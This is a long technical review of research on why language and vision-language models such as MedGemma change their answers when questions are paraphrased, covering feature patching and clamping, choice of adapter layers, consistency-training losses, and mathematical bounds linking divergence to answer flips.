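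In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test on all 158 flips in FlipBank, since one case can't show how common the effect is. Patching recovered 45% of the margin shift on average (95% confidence interval 40% to 50%) and completely reversed 23 flips (15%). It recovered less than a quarter of the shift in 43 cases, mostly where the feature had changed little. So Feature 3818 contributes to many of these flips but is rarely enough to explain one by itself.

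The same patch moved the margin by only 0.03 on average in 158 pairs without a flip. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the patch probably removed almost nothing in most of those pairs. In a separate check on 30 such pairs, the feature had changed noticeably in only three.

Patching requires both wordings, but a deployed model receives only one. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore tried clamping, which sets the feature to zero for every question. On 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR, clamping reduced the question-level flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative cut of 31%, and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Clamping a random feature of similar strength left the flip rate at 15.4%. On PadChest, clamping the original feature reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

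The effect is only partly specific to Feature 3818, because clamping any one of the four other features that changed most in FlipBank also cut flips by at least 18%. The benchmark has only 3,266 MIMIC-CXR questions after the judge's check, so the 4,407 questions must include some whose paraphrases the judge would have rejected. The flip rate fell most on paraphrases close to negation (from 28.4% to 17.6%), where bad paraphrases are most likely.

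A simpler remedy rewrites every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" without changing the model. This lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, and to 9.2% when combined with clamping. Since decoding was greedy, the remaining flips must come from wordings that the rewriting program failed to turn into the same text. A better program might therefore reduce flips more than clamping does, at least for questions about a known list of findings.

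### Lost information or a different reading

Rewording a question might change a model's answer because the new wording lacks information the model needs. Alternatively, the hidden states might still contain that information, but the later layers use it differently. To distinguish these possibilities, Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, used an unusual kind of rewording that replaces the names in a question with placeholders. For example, one question from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, gives the probability that a husband sets an alarm and that the alarm rings. The reworded version calls the husband X2 and the alarm X3 but keeps the numbers, causal structure and correct answer the same.

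Yu first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to identify the names used in the original questions. The probe chose from eleven common names and a category for the rest. Yu then tested it on the placeholder versions. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the probe was right 48% of the time even though the names were gone. After Yu trained a LoRA adapter on both versions of the questions, the probe's accuracy rose to 69.5%, and the model's accuracy on placeholder questions rose from 54.5% to about 89%. If the adapter had worked by making the model ignore the story, the probe's accuracy should have fallen.

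But the probe identifies the story, not the answer. A placeholder question that still contains the word "ringing" is easy to recognise as the one about alarms. The result is good evidence against one explanation of the adapter's success, but only indirect evidence that the untrained model had what it needed to answer correctly.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, probed more directly for the answer itself. He asked language models whether statements, some of them negated, were true, and compared their answers with probes of their hidden states. The probes could tell true from false at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave answers that didn't use this information. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant corrected the answers. This shows that a model can represent the right answer and still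 give the wrong one, although a negated statement is not a paraphrase.

### Copying an answer between versions

Yu's patching experiment copied the last token's hidden state from the original version of a question into the placeholder version. When he did this 80% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's layers, the placeholder version got the same answer as the original on 97% of 200 questions. He also copied hidden states from other questions:

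| Source of the copied hidden state | Same answer as the original version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 97.0% | 60.5% |
| Another question with the same answer | 96.5% | 62.0% |
| A random other question | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| Another question with a different answer | 17.5% | 41.0% |

The baseline for the 97% is the 68.5% agreement with random questions. That baseline is well above half, probably because the model gave one of the two answers much more often than the other, so two random questions often had the same answer. On Qwen2.5-14B, copying from the same question produced 99.5% agreement.

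The data support Yu's interpretation that the hidden state at this depth controls the answer. The second row of the table is evidence against his further claim that it carries content specific to each question, since a hidden state from an unrelated question with the same answer worked just as well. By this depth, the patch seems to transfer mostly a yes or a no.

Patching late layers always risks copying the answer itself. In the last layer, copying the answer token's state is nearly the same as copying the answer, which is why *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves that layer out. Agreement in Yu's result for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B should therefore be close to 100%, but it was 63.5%, which suggests a technical problem with the patch at that depth.

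If the hidden states of the two versions always differed by the same shift, a fixed correction could remove the difference without training. Yu estimated the average shift from 500 questions and added it to the hidden states of placeholder questions, but this changed nothing. More flexible corrections lowered accuracy, in one typical case from 54% to 48%. Renaming lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 33.5 points on CRASS, a benchmark of what-if questions, and Yu's best correction still left a gap of 31 points. The corrections worked better outside causal reasoning, where one reduced the gap on a set of logic puzzles from 9 points to 1.

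The CRASS result is more informative than the CLadder result because CLadder had almost no accuracy gap to correct. Qwen2.5-7B was 8 points more accurate with names than with placeholders on 200 questions, but only 1.9 points more accurate on 1,000 questions, a difference compatible with zero. The model was also right only about 55% of the time on yes/no questions, so many of the answers that the patch reliably transferred were close to guesses.

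Clamping Feature 3818 is also a fixed correction, and it removed about a third of MedGemma's flips. Yu's failures show that a fixed correction isn't always available, but they don't rule out partial corrections for other models and other kinds of rewording.

### Why the change shows up late

Other studies also place the change in the second half of the network. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models how far they agreed with political statements, then reworded the statements, for example from active to passive. Copying the last token's state from the original run into the run on the reworded statement restored the original opinion best in the middle-to-late layers. *Hallucination-R1* tracks the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one across layers. In its examples,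 this preference is similar for the original question and its paraphrase through the early and middle layers, then diverges in the later ones.

These methods are poorly suited to finding an early cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan, Yu, and Huang and colleagues all examined or patched the last token. If they replace its state in an early layer, later layers can still draw on the reworded question's other tokens and undo the patch. A difference that starts in the question's own tokens is therefore visible at the last token only after it has reached that position. Laubrock also swapped hidden states at other positions, between models at different stages of training. For negated statements, the statement's own tokens contributed in the first half of the network, and by the middle the effect had moved to the tokens after the statement.

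### Choosing where to train

Since Feature 3818 is in layer 17, Sadanandan and Behzadan placed their LoRA adapter in layers 15 to 19. They trained it to give paraphrases the same answer distribution and the correct answer. Then they tried other layers and compared the results on 355 validation questions:

| Layers with an adapter | Mean margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | |
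| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

All three adapters eliminated flips on these questions, so they differ only in their margins. The adapter on the early layers did best, although the analysis had pointed to the middle layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that an early adapter changes the hidden states before the wording can influence later processing. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the earlier layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another vision-language model, are more sensitive to a prompt's surface form than the later ones.

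The difference between 86% and 80% is small, and the adapters differ in size as well as position. The early, middle and late adapters cover eleven, five and nine layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan report 4.8 million weights for the early adapter, exactly half of what it would need with the settings they used for the middle one. Either they used smaller matrices for the early layers or the number is wrong. The comparison also leaves out accuracy, and a model that has become less certain about everything will have smaller margin differences too. The poor result for the late layers is more convincing, because that adapter had 7.9 million weights and the middle one had only 4.4 million.

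The choice of layer 17 also had a weakness. The researchers report that Feature 3818 predicts flips best at that layer and worse at layers 10 and 25. But McDougall and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, so Feature 3818 at layer 10 is unrelated to Feature 3818 at layer 17. The comparison would make sense only if the researchers had used layer 17's autoencoder for all three layers, and that autoencoder may describe the other two badly.

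Earlier research on editing facts in language models found the same mismatch. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses a form of activation patching to find the layers that matter for a fact, then edits the fact at various layers. The patching results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked beyond what the choice of layer already explained. Patching identifies states that can change an answer when replaced, but training changes weights, and a change in one layer affects everything after it. The best place for an adapter can therefore be well before the layer where the problem is easiest to see.

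Measurements of a model's internals can still help narrow down which layers to train. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) selects layers by switching them off and measuring the effect on the task. Adapters in the selected layers beat adapters in all layers on 11 reasoning tasks, with 70% fewer trainable weights. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) studies a model that fails in Arabic on 30% of the medical questions it gets right in English. The paper uses patching and a comparison of the two languages' output distributions to divide the network into five candidate ranges of layers, then chooses the range with the best performance on held-out questions. An adapter in that range beat an all-layer adapter trained with the same type of loss by 0.2 to 5 percentage points on four tests. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, raising the all-layer adapter's accuracy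 on the main test from 42.6% to 61.9%.

Restricting MedGemma's adapter to a few layers may matter most on unfamiliar images. In the revised PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compare an adapter in layers 15 to 19 with one in all 34 layers. On MIMIC-CXR, answers flipped slightly less often with the full adapter (3.3% against 4.2%), but accuracy was lower (84.3% against 89.9%). On PadChest, whose images come from Spain, accuracy was 40.0% with the full adapter and 82.1% with the restricted one. The comparison did not include the adapter in layers 0 to 10, so that adapter's advantage on the validation questions may not carry over to images from another hospital.

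## Training paraphrases to share one answer distribution

Sadanandan and Behzadan used the same loss for all the adapters they compared, whichever layers they were in. The loss is low when two wordings produce similar answer distributions and both distributions favour the correct answer. Each training example consists of an X-ray, a yes/no question about it, a paraphrase of the question and the correct answer. A training step goes as follows:

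1. Run the model on the X-ray with the original question, then again with the paraphrase.
2. At the first position of the answer, take the logits of "Yes" and "No" from each run and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Apply the softmax to each pair of logits to get two answer distributions, p and q.
4. Compute the symmetric KL divergence between p and q.
5. Add a task loss, here the cross-entropy of both distributions on the correct answer.
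6. Adjust the adapter's weights slightly to lower the total.

For a correct answer y, the total is

L = ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log q(y)]

where λ is the weight of the task loss, which Sadanandan and Behzadan set to 1. The two pleural questions, with margins of 8.75 and −0.625, have a divergence of 3.05. If the X-ray shows an effusion, the task loss adds 1.05, for a total of about 4.1. If it doesn't, the task loss adds 9.18 and the total is about 12.2. The divergence is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the correct answer, which is also why the model could collapse to "Yes" when the researchers left out the task loss.

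### Which answer moves

Training can bring two answer distributions together by moving either one. The table shows how strongly different losses push the two pleural margins, measured by the derivative of each loss with respect to the margin. (Real training adjusts weights that both questions share, so the margins would not move in exactly these proportions.)

| Loss | First question (margin 8.75) | Second question (margin −0.625) |
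|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KL | down, 0.33 | up, 1.39 |
| One-way KL, first distribution fixed | none | up, 0.65 |
| One-way KL, second distribution fixed | down, 0.65 | none |
| Jensen–Shannon | down, 0.0006 | up, 0.15 |

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose symmetric KL so that neither wording would be the target for the other. But its effect still depends on how certain the answers are. Here it pushes the uncertain answer about four times as hard as the confident one, so both will tend to end up near the confident answer, even if it is wrong.

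The task loss has to correct this when the confident answer is wrong. If there is no effusion, cross-entropy pushes the first margin down by 1.00 and the second down by 0.35. With λ = 1, the combined push on the first margin is 1.33 downwards, which is the correct direction, but the push on the second is 1.04 upwards, even though that margin was already on the correct side of zero. The model would at first lose its correct answer, and would recover it only once the first margin had fallen far enough.

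One-way KL holds the target distribution fixed and trains the answer distributions for the other wordings to match it. This makes sense if one wording, such as a standard phrasing, is known to be more reliable, though the model will then learn to repeat its mistakes on the other wordings. If the targets come from a frozen copy of the original model, they also protect against collapse, because a model that answers yes to every question will no longer match them.

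Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) use one-way targets in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their method, swarm distillation, picks two prompts at random, treats the answer distribution under the first as a constant and trains the distribution under the second to match it. The roles change from draw to draw, so every prompt serves as a target for the others. For the pleural pair, this would move one margin by 0.65 in one draw and the other margin by 0.65 in the reverse draw, so the confident answer would have no advantage.

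In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) chose Jensen–Shannon divergence as a more balanced measure than one-way KL. It cannot exceed log 2, so a single bad pair can't dominate the loss. But this bound also makes the gradient small when the model confidently gives opposite answers to two paraphrases. With margins of 8.75 and −8.75, the gradient on each margin has a magnitude of only 0.0007 under Jensen–Shannon divergence, compared with 0.50 under symmetric KL.

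### Tokens, pairs and weights

Elazar and colleagues restricted the loss to the answer subspace to preserve the model's other abilities. For a question about someone's birthplace, for instance, they compared only the probabilities of the places in their list of possible answers. When they used the full vocabulary instead, consistency after training was 62.0% rather than 64.0%, and accuracy was 46.5% rather than 47.4%.

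The subspace can also consist of labels rather than tokens. In swarm distillation, one prompt may ask whether a review is "positive" or "negative" and another whether it is "good" or "bad". Zhou and colleagues match the probabilities of the corresponding labels, so the two prompts can share an answer distribution even though their answer words differ.

Longer answers have too many possibilities to list, so Qiang and colleagues compare probabilities over the full vocabulary. If a paraphrase has the same number of words as the original, they compare the two outputs position by position. If the lengths differ, they first average each output's distributions over all positions. Averaging discards word order, so "London to Paris" and "Paris to London" have the same average if the model is certain of every word.

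Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis that retests several of these methods, points out a further weakness. During training, the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct preceding words. Two wordings can therefore have similar distributions in training even though the model would write different answers when continuing from its own words. Yes/no questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single token.

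With more than two wordings, researchers also have to decide which distributions to compare. Elazar and colleagues add up the divergences of all pairs, which means 190 comparisons for a fact with 20 wordings. Comparing each wording's distribution with the average of all 20 would take 20 comparisons. This would reduce total computation only slightly, because running the model on the wordings takes far more computation than comparing the results. Zhou and colleagues draw a few random pairs at each step, so they don't have to run every wording.

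Putting all the wordings of an example into one training step can also combine gradients that conflict. Sadrieh measured the gradient of the ordinary task loss separately for each wording, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. Including many wordings of one example also leaves room for fewer examples in each step.

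Researchers usually set the weight on the task loss by trial and error. In preliminary runs, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that raising this weight, λ, made the gains in consistency smaller, and lowering it risked a partial collapse. They describe λ = 1 as equal weighting, but their formula averages the two KL terms and sums the two cross-entropies. This gives the average cross-entropy, which rewards correct answers, twice the weight of the average KL term. Elazar and colleagues weighted the divergence instead and tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Qiang and colleagues tuned separate weights for the original wording, the reworded version and the divergence on every dataset.

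### What the divergence adds in language models

Elazar and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on ParaRel, their collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. Their task loss was BERT's original exercise of filling in a hidden word, applied to the same patterns. They trained on only three kinds of fact, such as the original language of a work, and tested on 25 others:

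| Training | Consistency | Accuracy | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Task loss only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Divergence and task loss | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Divergence only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The improvement carried over to kinds of fact that were not in the training data, which is encouraging for such a small training set. But nearly half of the gain in consistency (2.7 of 5.8 points) came from the task loss, which doesn't compare wordings. Training on the divergence alone produced the highest consistency, but its accuracy was below the 24.4% of a baseline that always gives the most common answer. After further training to answer questions about passages of text, the more consistent model did no better on reworded questions than ordinary BERT.

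Zhou and colleagues dropped the task loss so that they could train without correct answers. They used T0, a three-billion-parameter model that had learned many tasks from written instructions, and reworded the instructions rather than the content of the questions. To limit the risk of collapse, they trained a very small LoRA adapter and stopped at the point after which Fleiss' kappa only declined. Average kappa over 11 datasets rose from 0.384 to 0.440. Accuracy, computed from the average of all prompts' answer distributions, rose on nine of the 11. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of unlabelled examples, ten were enough for a clear gain.

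Results varied widely between datasets. On WSC, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. On the first part of ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another, kappa fell from 0.221 to 0.145 while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%. The largest gain in accuracy, from 64.6% to 75.2%, was on RTE, a similar task. Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on RTE using its correct answers, so that gain is probably inflated.

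Some of the improvement did not come from agreement between prompts. As a control, the researchers trained the model to match its own earlier answers to each prompt. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, this raised accuracy from 27.8% to 32.5%, compared with 34.2% for swarm distillation. But on RTE, the control made almost no difference. Swarm distillation did poorly in a later comparison with other training objectives.

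Qiang and colleagues returned to using correct answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to interpret requests to a voice assistant. In "wake me up at five am this week", for example, the model had to recognise that the user wanted to set an alarm and pick out the time and date. Their method, prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence to cross-entropy on the original and reworded requests. They measured how much performance dropped, in relative terms, when the requests were paraphrased:

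| Training | Drop in recognising the intention | Drop in picking out details |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for original requests only | 8.62% | 16.14% |
| Plus divergence | 7.79% | 15.10% |
| Plus correct answers for about 6,000 paraphrases | 5.92% | 8.89% |
| Plus both (PPCL) | 3.69% | 6.36% |
| Plus correct answers for about 50,000 paraphrases | 3.69% | 4.24% |

The divergence did little by itself but helped noticeably once the paraphrases had correct answers too. For recognising the intention, adding it to 6,000 paraphrases worked as well as training on 50,000 without it. For picking out details, the larger set was better. PPCL is therefore most attractive when good paraphrases are scarce, and language models have since made them cheap to produce. (The published averages for PPCL, a recovery of 59% and 69% of the lost performance, also include replacements that merely sound similar,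 such as "mi moore" for "me more", as well as synonyms.)

Sadrieh's more recent tests are less favourable to PPCL. They cover four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 datasets with different tasks. On the two Llama models, PPCL produced the lowest divergence of any method when the examples were new but the tasks and wordings were not. That advantage disappeared when both the tasks and the wordings were new. PPCL had the best scores of any method on the larger Llama model, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording.

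Models trained in the ordinary way on shuffled wordings were usually at least as accurate as those trained with PPCL. The comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of the divergence, since Sadrieh chose its weight using only the smallest Llama model. PPCL also needs all wordings of an example in the same batch, which did worse than shuffling even without the divergence. Still, low divergence on familiar wordings is clearly not enough to predict consistency on new ones.

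### Aligning representations in vision-language models

An earlier approach for vision-language models compares hidden representations instead of answers. Kant and colleagues call theirs ConClaT, short for "Contrast and Classify Training". The model combines an image and a question into a single vector z, from which a classifier picks an answer. The contrastive loss for a pair of paraphrases with vectors z and z⁺ is

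−log [e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(s(z, z_k)/τ)]

where s is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity. Lowering this loss brings the vectors of paraphrases together and moves those of questions with other answers apart. Questions that merely share the same answer also count as matches, but paraphrases get more weight.

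Including examples that must be kept apart prevents the model from giving everything the same vector. Kant and colleagues included questions about the same image that have different answers, which the model can distinguish only from the question. They also included similar questions that have different answers, where the difference often lies in the image. They trained the classifier in separate batches, using cross-entropy on the correct answers.

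The researchers tested ConClaT on about 40,000 questions, each of which people had reworded in three ways. The baseline, trained on the same machine-made paraphrases with cross-entropy alone, gave at least partly correct answers to all four wordings of 52.36% of the questions. ConClaT raised this consistency score to 53.99% and accuracy on the standard benchmark from 66.31% to 66.98%. The comparison isolates the contrastive loss, which had a small effect. The order of training mattered more, as the consistency score fell to 49.20% when the researchers finished the contrastive training before starting to train on the answers.

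Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, since the remaining differences can still change the classifier's output. Sadrieh found evidence of this gap in language models using CoIN, another contrastive method. CoIN normally aligns the vectors at the end of the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when someone asks it a question. Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the end of the prompt. The alignment there became much stronger in both models tested, but neither became more robust to rewording, and one model's score fell by 4.4 percentage points.

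Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, go back to comparing answer distributions, but train the model while it is being tested. For each test question, they take one to four gradient steps on several rewordings of it. One part of their loss is the cross-entropy between every pair of distributions, in both directions, and another trains the wordings on a consensus label. Cross-entropy between distributions differs from KL divergence because

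CE(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

where H(p), the entropy, measures how uncertain p is. Two wordings that both give yes a probability of 50% have a KL divergence of zero, yet their cross-entropy adds up to 1.39 over the two directions. The loss therefore pushes the model towards certainty as well as agreement.

On reworded questions, this method raised the consistency of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, from 65.8% to 93.6%, and its accuracy from 66.7% to 72.1%. The consistency figure needs some caution because the method trains on the same wordings that the test scores, and it keeps whichever step makes the answers most alike. The rise in accuracy is more convincing because the method never sees the correct answers.

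### Training MedGemma on 500 pairs

For the MedGemma experiment, Sadanandan and Behzadan used 500 pairs of yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, none of which appeared in the test set or in FlipBank. They went through the pairs three times in batches of eight, which amounts to fewer than 200 updates. Most of the improvement came during the first pass. With the adapter in layers 15 to 19, the results were:

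| | MIMIC-CXR, before | MIMIC-CXR, after | PadChest, before | PadChest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean margin difference | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On the 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, the trained model answered yes to 76 and no to 82, so it had not collapsed to a single answer. The 250 PadChest questions test whether the adapter works on images from a hospital not represented in its training data.

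On MIMIC-CXR, the number of questions with flips fell from 23 to 7 out of 158. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a p-value of 0.002, but their test treats the two results as coming from separate groups of questions. A paired test is more suitable because the questions are the same. It gives a p-value of about 0.005 even in the least favourable case, where all seven flips are on questions that did not flip before. The reduction is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because seven flips in 158 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 9%.

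The test is much less informative about accuracy. The model went from 133 correct answers to 130, which is not a significant change, but a sample of this size could easily miss a real loss of several points. The three-point gain on PadChest is equally uncertain. The denominator for the PadChest percentages is also unclear, since neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number. Both would fit 500 comparisons, perhaps two paraphrases for each question.

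Larger samples are available in the revised PSF-Med, where Sadanandan and Behzadan tested an adapter in the same layers and counted flips per paraphrase:

| Image collection | Paraphrases | Flip rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 8,938 | 6.7%, 4.2% | 88.3%, 89.9% |
| PadChest (Spain) | 59,573 | 13.1%, 7.5% | 59.0%, 82.1% |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 24,345 | 12.7%, 8.5% | 57.2%, 74.7% |

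Flips fell in all three collections, which makes the basic result more convincing. But on MIMIC-CXR the relative reduction was 37%, compared with 70% in the small test. The 70% may have been due to chance, or the judge may have removed the kinds of paraphrase on which the adapter had helped most. On PadChest, the reduction was 43% in both tests.

Better consistency alone does not explain the large accuracy gains on data from abroad. Accuracy rose by 23 points on the larger set but by only three on the evenly split PadChest questions. If most questions in the larger set have the same answer, a model can gain a lot there by giving that answer more often, which would not help on an evenly split set. Some of the 23 points may come from such a shift.

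In the smaller tests, margin differences fell by 80% and flips by 70% on MIMIC-CXR, while on PadChest margin differences fell by 68% and flips by 43%. Margin differences fell more partly because the loss also acts on pairs whose answers already agree. If training divided every margin by five, the mean margin difference would fall by 80% and every flip would remain. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report how large the margins were after training, so some of the reduction in margin differences may reflect lower confidence.

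The number of flipped answers is only loosely connected to the mean margin difference. With the adapter, no answers flipped on the validation questions, where the mean difference was 0.38, but seven flipped on the test questions, where it was 0.33. An adapter of the same size in layers 5 to 9 had a mean difference of 0.30 on the validation questions, so the choice of layers 15 to 19 probably wasn't responsible for the improvement.

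Sadanandan and Behzadan trained with the divergence alone and with both terms, but they left out a more important comparison, training with cross-entropy alone. Cross-entropy on the correct answer already pushes the margins of both wordings towards the same side of zero, and in the experiments with BERT and LLaMA-7B the task loss accounted for much of the gain. Without an adapter trained only on correct answers, we can't tell how many of MedGemma's flips disappeared because its answer distributions were trained to match.

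## What a small divergence says about the final answer

Training brought MedGemma-4B's answer distributions for paraphrased questions much closer together, yet some of its answers still flipped. A small divergence doesn't guarantee a stable answer even with greedy decoding, and sampled answers can differ when the distributions are identical. How often answers flip despite a small divergence depends mainly on how many questions a model answers with a margin close to zero.

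### Symmetric KL when there are two answers

Let p be the probability of yes under one wording and m the margin, and let p′ and m′ be the same quantities under a paraphrase. The two directions of the KL divergence are

KL(p‖p′) = p log(p/p′) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − p′)]

KL(p′‖p) = p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

Adding them and collecting terms gives

(p − p′) × {log(p/p′) − log[(1 − p)/(1 − p′)]}

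The part in braces is the same as log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p′/(1 − p′)]. Since the margin is log[p/(1 − p)], this is m − m′. Symmetric KL averages the two directions, so

D = ½ (p − p′)(m − m′)

The formula measures how far apart the two wordings are, but not whether zero lies between their margins. Two pairs show what this means in practice (divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms):

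| Pair | Probabilities of yes | Margins | Symmetric KL | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.0008 | yes |
| Confident | 0.99 and 0.70 | 4.60 and 0.85 | 0.54 | no |

The loss is almost 700 times larger for the confident pair, whose answer doesn't change. The gradient has the same bias. The derivative of D with respect to m is

½ [(p − p′) + p(1 − p)(m − m′)]

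Training pushes each margin of the near-tie pair with a strength of 0.02. The push is stronger on the confident pair, whose answer is already stable, at 0.16 on the higher margin and 0.54 on the lower one.

Training on answer distributions is reasonable if people use the probabilities themselves. A doctor might treat a 70% chance of an effusion very differently from a 99% chance, but should be equally cautious at 51% and 49%. It is poorly suited to stopping answers from flipping.

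The push on the near-tie pair doesn't remove the flip either. The two margins are equally far from zero, so the loss pushes them towards each other with equal strength and they meet at zero. Until they meet, one answer is still yes and the other no. (This assumes that the margins move independently. In a real model they share weights, and other training examples will usually break the symmetry.)

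### A flip that appears while the divergence falls

Suppose a model gives two wordings margins of +3 and +1, so it answers yes to both. After training, the margins are +0.1 and −0.1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of yes | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| Symmetric KL | 0.222 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 0.222 | 0.050 |
| Difference between margins | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Flip | no | yes |

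Symmetric KL has fallen about 44-fold and the other two distances have also shrunk, but the answer now flips between paraphrases. Replacing KL with total variation would not have prevented the flip, because total variation also does not account for which side of zero the margins are on.

Whether training would make this move depends on the correct answer. With equal weights on the terms of Sadanandan and Behzadan's combined loss, the total would rise from 0.58 to 1.39 if the correct answer is yes, so gradient descent would avoid the move. If the correct answer is no, the total would fall from 4.58 to 1.39. In that case the model starts out consistently wrong, and its margins have to cross zero before it is consistently right. If they cross at different times and training stops in between, the question has a new flip. A few new flips of this kind would be a sign of progress, although they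 raise the flip rate as much as any others.

### A bound on flips

A small average divergence does limit the number of flips if every answer has a clear lead. Yu gives a bound for this case. Let g be a lower limit on the gap in probability between the top two answers under the original wording, for every question, and let G be the mean symmetric KL between the wordings. Then

share of questions that flip ≤ √(2G) / g

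The proof has four steps:

1. A flip needs a minimum total variation. For a new answer to overtake the old one, the probability that the old answer loses and the probability that the new one gains must add up to at least g. Neither amount can exceed the total variation, so the total variation must be at least g/2.
2. Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some value is at most its mean divided by that value. The share of flips is therefore at most the mean total variation divided by g/2.
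3. Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL. Total variation is at most √(KL/2) in either direction, and so it is also at most √(D/2).
4. Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root. The mean of several square roots is never larger than the square root of their mean, so the mean total variation is at most √(G/2).

Combining these gives a bound of (2/g) × √(G/2) = √(2G)/g. If the top answer always leads by at least 0.5, as with 75% against 25%, and G is 0.005, the bound is 20%.

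Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the total variation removes the need for Jensen's inequality and gives a tighter bound, 2G/g², which is the square of Yu's. With this bound, at most 4% of the answers in the same example can flip.

Near-ties make both versions uninformative because g has to hold for every question. A single question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 reduces g to 0.02. With G at 0.0008, Yu's bound on the fraction of answers that flip is then 2, although that fraction can't exceed 1. Yu notes this problem and doesn't base his conclusions on the bound.

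A better version counts the near-ties separately. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that for any threshold h

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × (mean total variation) / h

where F(h) is the share of questions on which the top answer leads by less than h. The formula simply assumes that all of these questions flip and applies Markov's inequality to the rest. Felicio uses it to compare two models, but the proof works for any two distributions, so it also covers two wordings put to one model.

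Suppose the top answer leads by less than 0.2 on 10% of the questions and the mean total variation is 0.01. The bound on how often the final answer changes is then 10% for these near-ties plus 10% for the remaining questions. Training can lower the second part by making the distributions more alike, but it can also raise the first part if it makes the model less certain. In the example with margins of +3 and +1, the lead under the original wording fell from 0.91 to 0.05.

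### Counting flips in altered models

Bounds describe the worst case. To find out what usually happens, Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open language models. Most of the alterations were forms of compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization), setting some weights to zero (pruning) or removing whole layers. Others added random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. A flip here is a change in the most probable next token.

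The flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the mean total variation is 0.10, roughly 10% of the top tokens change.

KL was much harder to convert into a flip rate. (Felicio measured KL from the original to the copy, which is nearly the same as the symmetric form when changes are small.) The flip rate was roughly the square root of KL times a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens had changed.

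The square root follows from the yes/no formula. When the margin changes only a little, the probability of yes changes by about p(1 − p) times as much, so

D ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(m − m′)²

Halving the change in the margin reduces the divergence to a quarter. The number of flips only halves, because an answer flips when the change moves its margin past zero. Suppose 10% of the questions have margins within 1 of zero, spread evenly, and a change moves every margin by 0.5 in a random direction. Then 5% of the questions are close enough to flip, and half of those move towards zero, so 2.5% flip. With a change of 0.25, 1.25% flip.

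Reducing KL by a large fraction therefore reduces flips by a smaller fraction. Felicio saw this in versions of Google's Gemma 3 models that had been trained to tolerate four-bit storage. Their KL was 29% to 57% of that from ordinary four-bit rounding, but flips were 55% to 77% as frequent, close to the square root of the KL ratio.

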